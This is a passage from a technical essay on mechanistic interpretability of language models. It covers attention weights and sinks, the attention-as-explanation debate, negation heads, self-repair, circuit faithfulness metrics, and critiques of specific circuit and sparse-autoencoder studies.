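The attention weight is a poor guide to the contribution of the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Separators received very large weights but contributed little, because the transformed vector tended to be shorter when the weight was larger (correlation −0.69). Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that heads attend to separators when there is nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors support this.

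Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors, but the attention weight on a word hardly depended on how common it was. If newer models work the same way, the weight on a common word such as "not" would overstate how much it contributes to a head's output. But Kobayashi and colleagues tested only BERT and a translation model.

Length also doesn't show direction. A long vector adds nothing to the difference between the logits for "Italy" and "Spain" if it is perpendicular to the direction that separates them, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Splitting a head's logit contribution by source token, as Chughtai and colleagues did, accounts for direction but not for what later heads and MLPs do with the head's output.

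### Tokens that carry other tokens' information

The vector that a head reads at a token may contain information from earlier tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, though nothing about these two words explains the link.

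The researchers found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written information about Zambia at "a". The later head tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27.

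Negation poses the same problem. In Gemma 3-12B, "not" affects the final position mainly through other words, so a heatmap for that position could show almost no weight on "not" even when the negation changes the answer.

### Why does the first token get so much weight?

In the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, most of the attention weight from the final position went to the first token, which marks the start of the text, and to the final token itself. Tokens that receive a large weight regardless of the text's content are called attention sinks.

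*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the first token's role to the rule that each position can read only itself and earlier ones, which lets every later token read the first. The first token can read only itself, so its vector is the same with and without "not" and can't carry information about the Colosseum. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. Its keys are short too, but they point in a direction that matches many queries well.

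*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even without the start marker. It also cites experiments in which preventing a later token from reading earlier ones was enough to turn that token into a sink.

The current token is different because, by the middle layers, the vector at "of" can already contain information that earlier heads collected about the Colosseum and "not". A head that attends to its own position moves nothing between tokens, but it can still transform this information and change the answer. Zhou and colleagues report only the combined weight on the two tokens, so their figures don't show how much attention is idle.

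Weight on the first token can also matter indirectly because it leaves less for "Colosseum", so moving weight to a sink is one way to switch a head off. Sinks at later positions may also carry useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis arguing that sinks encode global information that affects the output. In those models, sinks can also form at parts of the image, and the vectors there can collect information from earlier positions.

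### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention patterns concerned older models. Many text classifiers at the time used a recurrent network, which reads words in order and combines information from neighbouring ones. A single attention layer weighted the resulting vectors, and researchers often presented these weights as showing which words led to the prediction.

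*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for attention weights to be a faithful explanation of why a model made its prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. In models with a recurrent network, the average rank correlation with gradients (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation) was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that processed each word separately before attention, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because each of its vectors can contain information from every word.

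To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping the vectors fixed. One model gave a high weight to "waste" in a negative film review. An alternative set of weights favoured "was" and produced almost the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading, since highlighting "was" would be equally justified.

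One possible reason is that the vectors had become similar. In the extreme case where every token has the same vector $v$, the attention layer's output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j v = v,$$

whatever the weights. The weights can matter only as far as the vectors differ. On a dataset of hospital records, changing the weights did alter the predictions for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their records were strong evidence.

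In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the results on correlation but dispute the argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and didn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one of several possible explanations.

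"Attention is not not Explanation" begins by testing whether classifiers need attention at all. On several datasets, giving every word the same attention weight hardly reduced accuracy. If a prediction stays the same when the weights are changed on such a task, that is little evidence about attention in general.

They then tested whether the learned weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context, and compared them with other weights. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

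| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked best on these datasets, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial model in the last row learned to imitate the original model's predictions while using different weights. For each text, its training minimised

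$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, the second measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the adversarial weights guided the simple model as well as the original ones did.

The adversarial model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone looking for one faithful explanation. They think whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the computation or only plausible to a person.

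*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a third position, arguing that researchers who want to rank the input words by importance should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Kobayashi and colleagues instead still analyzed attention, but included in their analysis the vectors that the attention weights leave out.

These experiments don't show whether a particular head in a transformer matters, because the classifiers had only one attention layer. A current language model has hundreds of heads and many later steps that can amplify or cancel a head's output. It is still true that a pattern explains an answer only if the tokens with high weights contribute to that answer and changing the weights changes it.

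### A head that attends less to the entity

When Gemma 3-12B replaces its original answer, negation reduces head L31H13's attention to entity words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. This drop suggests that the head is a major reason the model stops answering "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues tested this on 1,540 negated prompts by restoring only what the head reads from the entity words in the affirmative version. This closed 0.8% of the difference in preference between the negated and affirmative prompts. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.158), and that of the alternative fell by 0.028. The effect is measurable, but it makes the original answer only about 14% more likely. The attention figures come from two factual datasets and the restoration results from six, but this is unlikely to explain the large contrast between them.

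Restoring one head may have little effect because many other heads make the same change, and the data support this explanation. When Yoon and colleagues restored what all heads in layers 28 to 31 read from the entity words, they closed 15.6% of the difference on the same prompts, about twenty times as much as with L31H13 alone. The changes in attention were also spread across many heads. The top 1% of heads after layer 24 accounted for 4.1% of the total change in attention, whereas the top 1% of neurons accounted for 39.7% of the positive attribution score.

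Yoon and colleagues obtained 21.4% by restoring five heads together, but this is weaker evidence for this reply. They restored the heads' whole outputs, including information from the relation and other words, so the 21.4% can't be compared directly with the 0.8%.

The results for five heads seem to contradict the idea that many heads share this work. These heads, which include L31H13, are the ones whose attention to the entity falls most under negation, yet what they read from the entity words on affirmative prompts gives the original answer very little support. However, log-probability hardly changes when the model is nearly certain. If "Madrid" has a probability of 99.3%, lowering its logit by 1 changes its log-probability by only about 0.01. Other heads may also have compensated. Measuring the logit difference between "Madrid" and a fixed alternative would avoid the problem with log-probability.

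A group of redundant heads can matter even when each head has little effect alone, but a single head's attention pattern can't show whether such a group exists. The pattern also doesn't show what the head promotes in place of the original answer. In an example where the original answer was "Red", the change in L31H13's output lowered "Red" and raised words related to black, but the model answered "Blue".

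### Do the weights or the values change?

Restoring what a head reads from "Spain" reverses both the change in attention weight and any change in the value vector. If only L31H13's attention weight changed, the entity words would keep about 24% of their original contribution. If the value vector also supported the original answer half as strongly as before, they would keep about 12%.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the entity words' effect mainly to the weights, but they have published no results that support this. The appendix they cite for separate tests of the claim does not contain them, and they note there that the curve for the entity words does not distinguish between the two changes.

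In "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the name comes before "not", so any change in what a head reads directly from the name must come from the attention weights. In "What is not the capital of India?", "India" comes after "not", so both the weights and the values can change. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would be informative, and combining the weights from one version of a question with the values from the other would test the claim directly.

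### What makes a head attend to a token?

Confirming that the weights changed doesn't explain why L31H13 attends less to "Spain". Earlier attribution graphs couldn't explain such changes because they held the attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, extended the graphs to include the causes of attention.

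Their method starts from the score that a head gives a pair of positions before softmax. It uses sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of latents, then multiplies out the product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m(x_i)\,\alpha_n(x_j)\; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n + \text{remaining terms}.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remaining terms come from biases and the autoencoders' reconstruction error. Each term in the double sum is the contribution to the score from a pair of latents, one at the current position and one at the position being read.

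The following invented scores show what the method could reveal about a head that attends from "of" to "Colosseum".

| Source at "of" | Latent at "Colosseum" | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for "a country comes next" | Landmark | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Latent for negation | Landmark | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Bias | Proper name | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | 1.7 |

In this example, L31H13 attends less to "Colosseum" because a latent for negation lowers that token's score. A drop of 1.8 would be about enough to produce the fall in attention if all other scores stayed the same. But the weight would fall just as far if the score for "Colosseum" stayed at 3.5 and every other token's score rose by 1.8. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the scores but doesn't automatically show which competing tokens matter.

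Each head's calculated contribution to a link between two latents depends on the attention weight, but also on how active the latents are and what the head's value and output matrices do to the first one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"), a task close to negation. The researchers found that latents for "opposite" on the query side helped determine where the relevant heads attended. When they weakened these latents in the query, the model began to predict "petit" ("small") and its synonyms instead. The same test could show whether a latent for "not" makes L31H13 attend less to the entity.

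In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't match. Attention to "banana" could therefore support either "Yes" or "No", depending on the head. When the researchers weakened a latent for yellow and added one for red in the queries of these heads, both the attention patterns and the answer changed.

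The interventions also showed that heads compensate for each other. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". To prevent this, Kamath and colleagues had to change what about 3% to 10% of the heads responded to. When they kept the other heads' attention patterns from changing, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Testing L31H13 alone could therefore underestimate its role.

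Other methods besides sparse autoencoders can break down attention scores. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces the signals passed between GPT-2's attention heads on the Mary and John task and finds details of the redundant paths involved. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the features that queries and keys share without training another model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, which leaves fewer links to explain.

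All these methods still have to connect where a head attends with what it writes. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) cautions that the latents that matter for one may not matter for the other. The attention score can also depend on the balance of many pairs of latents, so a short explanation may leave out much of what determines it.

An explanation that works well for one kind of prompt may also be incomplete. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head from the Zambia example attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text, however, many examples didn't clearly fit this rule. Another head had three unrelated uses, involving years, long words and line breaks. L31H13 may also have other uses outside questions about facts and images.

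### What a pattern can support

An attention pattern is most reliable for ruling out a direct connection. If a head at the final position gives "not" almost no weight, it takes almost nothing directly from the position of "not" unless the transformed vector there is exceptionally long. In the BERT head with the greatest variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest, so even there a weight of 0.001 would rarely matter. A low weight doesn't rule out information from "not" reaching the head through other tokens.

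A consistent difference between a head's attention patterns on paired prompts is evidence of what the head responds to. To show that L31H13 responds to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word, researchers would need to compare its patterns when "not" is inserted with its patterns when a neutral word such as "indeed" is inserted.

Changes in attention are also useful for choosing which heads to test, as Yoon and colleagues did. A researcher who claims that a head brings "Madrid" to the final position also has to examine the vector it writes. Showing that this changes the answer requires altering the head's contribution and measuring the result. For L31H13, such a test supports a small role in lowering the original answer, much smaller than the drop in attention suggests.

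## How far can a reported circuit be trusted?

Restoring what head L31H13 reads from words such as "Spain" had little effect. The head may hardly matter, or other components may have compensated for the change. Tests of whole circuits are ambiguous in the same way, because their results depend on how the rest of the model responds and on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove.

### Components that make up for a loss

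Wang and colleagues saw such compensation in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copied "Mary" after the main copying heads were removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt.

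A layer's total effect should usually be larger than its direct effect, because removing the layer also takes its output away from later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. After the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate.

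Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely between prompts, and some predictions improved without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, because removing a head often shortens the vector at that position, and normalisation then scales up what remains.

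Researchers disagree about whether the other compensating components are inactive until something breaks. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, argue that some are. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main copying heads lowered the margin between the two names from 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added up. A completely inactive backup looks just like an irrelevant head in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone:

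$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $S$ is the set of main heads and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the change in the model's output. Ranking heads by this score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers first removed a different set of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 0.40, so the method finds backups for particular heads.

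Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the normal activation, −1 for the activation from the opposite statement and 0 for the midpoint. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

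$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. The component contributes −1 to the right verdict in the normal model, +1 at the midpoint and +3 after a full swap. A researcher who sees only the first and last values might think the component had changed its behavior to compensate for the swap, but it follows the same rule throughout. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main signal in this way.

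The same calculation shows why setting an activation to zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes further than swapping in the false statement's value (a dose of −1). For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it.

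Ahmad and colleagues make a good case that many apparent repairs are effects that were already present but held back until the ablation. Their claim to have found the single mechanism goes further than the evidence, which comes mainly from one task and from components they selected for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten testable heads matched their account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, copy suppression fell almost to nothing while the backup response grew.

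Under either account, researchers studying negation would learn more by removing, as a group, the heads that read "Spain" and then remeasuring each remaining head.

### A score that depends on the test

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. For the Mary and John sentences, this is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with only the circuit intact}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}.$$

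Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were generally lower when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position.

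A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a large gap between the two methods in the real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

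A score above 100% means that the circuit exaggerates the behaviour, perhaps because the researchers left out components that oppose it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348% for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 7% for one in a Gemma model, both for sentences that are ambiguous at first. Because high and low scores can cancel out, Haklay and colleagues also count how often the circuit and the full model predict the same token.

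Faithfulness is still meaningful. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation keeps what all the sentences have in common, such as the need for a name, while zero ablation removes it. In tiny transformers built from known programs, a connection that carried only token positions belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, because positions are the same in every prompt. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

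Mean ablation tests whether a model needs a head by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. For negation, the choice of prompts is critical. The negation signal is similar across questions, so an average over negated prompts would keep much of it, and a head that supplies the signal could look unnecessary. An average over affirmative prompts would show that the model needs the head.

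### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score does not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

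For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is true could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both procedures always give the right output, but through different steps. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate procedures by intervening on the neurons that were supposed to carry the intermediate results. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

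As the small networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so these counts may not apply to them. Some of the circuits may also differ only in unimportant connections. But Hochman and colleagues found that real models can also have several routes to one answer.

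Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one circuit can explain the same behavior. If the aim is to predict or control the model, two circuits that work equally well may both be useful. It matters more when a researcher claims to have found how the model works, as in the debate over whether negation suppresses the original answer or builds a new one. In that case, a circuit that passes its tests supports one account over the other only if a circuit based on the rival account fails the same tests.

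### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find layers that seemed to store facts, then changed a fact by rewriting one layer's weights, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits also worked in layers where tracing had found little effect.

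Later components read a running total of earlier outputs, so a researcher can add a new answer at a layer that never supplied the old one. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 8 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer even if layer 6 had contributed nothing to "Seattle".

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit that should match tracing more closely. For one of them, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted success much better. Tracing may still correctly show which activations carry information about the entity, but it doesn't show where a new fact is easiest to write. Nor does a successful edit show where the old fact was stored.

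### A negation circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* claims to have found a small circuit for negation in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12. The researchers wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. For each pair, they calculated

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated}),$$

where $t$ is a target word that is the same in both. NES stands for "negation effect score". A positive score means that the target is less likely after the negation, and the study counts this as a failure.

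Whether a positive score is a failure depends on the target word, which the study never specifies. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the negation, so the obvious target is the word that completes both, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". "France" should become less likely after "Paris is not the capital of", so a positive score would be the right response. The study's rule makes sense only if the target fits the negated sentence, as "Spain" does.

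The average score for capitals was 2.04, so the target was typically about 7.7 times less likely after negation. The study reports a 100% failure rate for this template, but if the target was "France", its probability correctly fell every time. That still wouldn't prove that the model understood the negation, because "not" also makes many other continuations plausible. Comparing the probability of "France" with that of another country would be a better test.

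The researchers then used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump", to look for heads that affect the score. They ran the model on the negated sentence but replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from the affirmative sentence. They ranked the heads on 938 pairs and tested the top ones on 402 others. Setting these heads to zero raised the score for all five forms of negation, while removing random heads had little effect. The researchers concluded that the heads help the model process negation.

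Both interventions change only the negated run, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less likely in that run.

| Negated run | Log-probability, affirmative | Log-probability, negated | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Selected heads set to zero | −1.0 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| Selected heads given affirmative values | −1.0 | −2.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything at the last token given affirmative values | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

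A head that helps the model recall "France" with or without "not" would also raise the score when researchers remove it from the negated run. To rule out this explanation, they would have to remove the same heads from the affirmative run too. If the target became equally less likely in both runs, the heads would help the model predict the word but not process the negation. The comparison with random heads can't distinguish between these roles.

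In their next test, which they call a "rescue", the researchers set the heads to zero, then replaced the zeros with the heads' values from the affirmative run. They expected the score to return towards its starting point, but it moved further away, as in the third row of the table. They take this as proof that the heads carry an affirmative signal. However, such a signal should make the negated run more like the affirmative one and move the score towards zero, as in the last row.

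The "rescue" is also not a separate test, because the new values overwrite the zeros and the result is the same as patching the heads directly, which is how the researchers selected them. The rescue does show that the selection holds on new sentences. A real rescue would restore the heads' own values from the negated run, but that would just undo the ablation.

The final test used xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. The average score was 0.762 normally, 0.755 with eight heads removed and 0.764 after the "rescue". Removing the heads therefore made the target about 0.7% more likely in the negated sentences, and the "rescue" left it about 0.2% less likely than normal. If the effect of removal varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.005, so the drop of 0.007 could easily be chance. Even a real drop of this size would be far too small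 to show that the model relies on these heads for negation in ordinary text.

Removing the heads lowered the score on xNot360 but raised it in the main test. The study suggests that the heads favour affirmative statements in its own sentences, so removing them can help the model process "not" correctly, while in xNot360 they may amplify the negation. This explanation fits the results only if a higher score is better, as it would be with "France" as the target. By the study's own rule, a lower score is better, so the removal was harmful in the main test and an improvement on xNot360.

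In the experiments, some heads in layers 4 to 6 affect the target's probability in the negated sentences more than random heads do. This doesn't establish that these heads form a negation circuit, or even whether removing them makes the model's answers better or worse.

### Do labelled latents detect a concept or a word?

Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents also depend on how researchers label the latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each latent, often just three, into ordinary text.

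Inserting words such as "wait" or "therefore" made between 45% and 90% of the latents more active, so these words may explain much of the latents' apparent link to reasoning. This range includes small increases and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues cover in most detail, 23% to 66% of the latents responded strongly.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents by having Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. The model wrote ordinary text that activated a latent, and reworded passages of reasoning until the latent barely activated. None met their definition of a genuine reasoning latent. The standard is strict, since the search could continue for ten rounds and a few counterexamples were enough to reject a latent. Running the same search on latents with a clear meaning would show whether any label can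 pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents.

The method used to train sparse autoencoders may itself favour cue words, because it penalises every latent the autoencoder uses. Suppose a cue word is represented by a vector of length 1 along a single direction, while the content of the reasoning is represented by a vector of the same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 in each. If the penalty reduces every value by 0.2 and sets anything below that to zero, the cue keeps a value of 0.8 and the content of the reasoning disappears.

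A latent labelled "negation" could likewise be detecting only the word "not". The latents that Tariq and colleagues found responded to several forms of negation, so they don't detect just one word, but they could still be detecting a list of words. A response to "not" is expected, since the word is part of the meaning, but it is harder to tell whether the latent also responds to what "not" applies to. "The Colosseum, which is not a temple, is in the country of" contains "not" but should still end in "Italy". A latent that helps the model avoid "Italy" should be less active at the end of this sentence than at the end of "The Colosseum is not in the country of".

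### Checks for a circuit claim

- Work through the score by hand for one prompt. Which words does it compare, and should a correct answer raise or lower it?
- Find out what the researchers put in place of the activations they removed, and whether the result holds with another choice.
- See whether they made the same change on the affirmative prompt, or on one with a neutral word such as "indeed". An equal effect there means that the component is not specific to negation.
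- Look for a test on new prompts that also differs from the method used to select the components.
- If removing one component has little effect, look for a test that removes several together.
- Compare the circuit with the full model on individual prompts as well as on average, and with a rival circuit of the same size.
- For a labelled latent, look for text that contains the cue word without the meaning, and text that has the meaning without the cue word.
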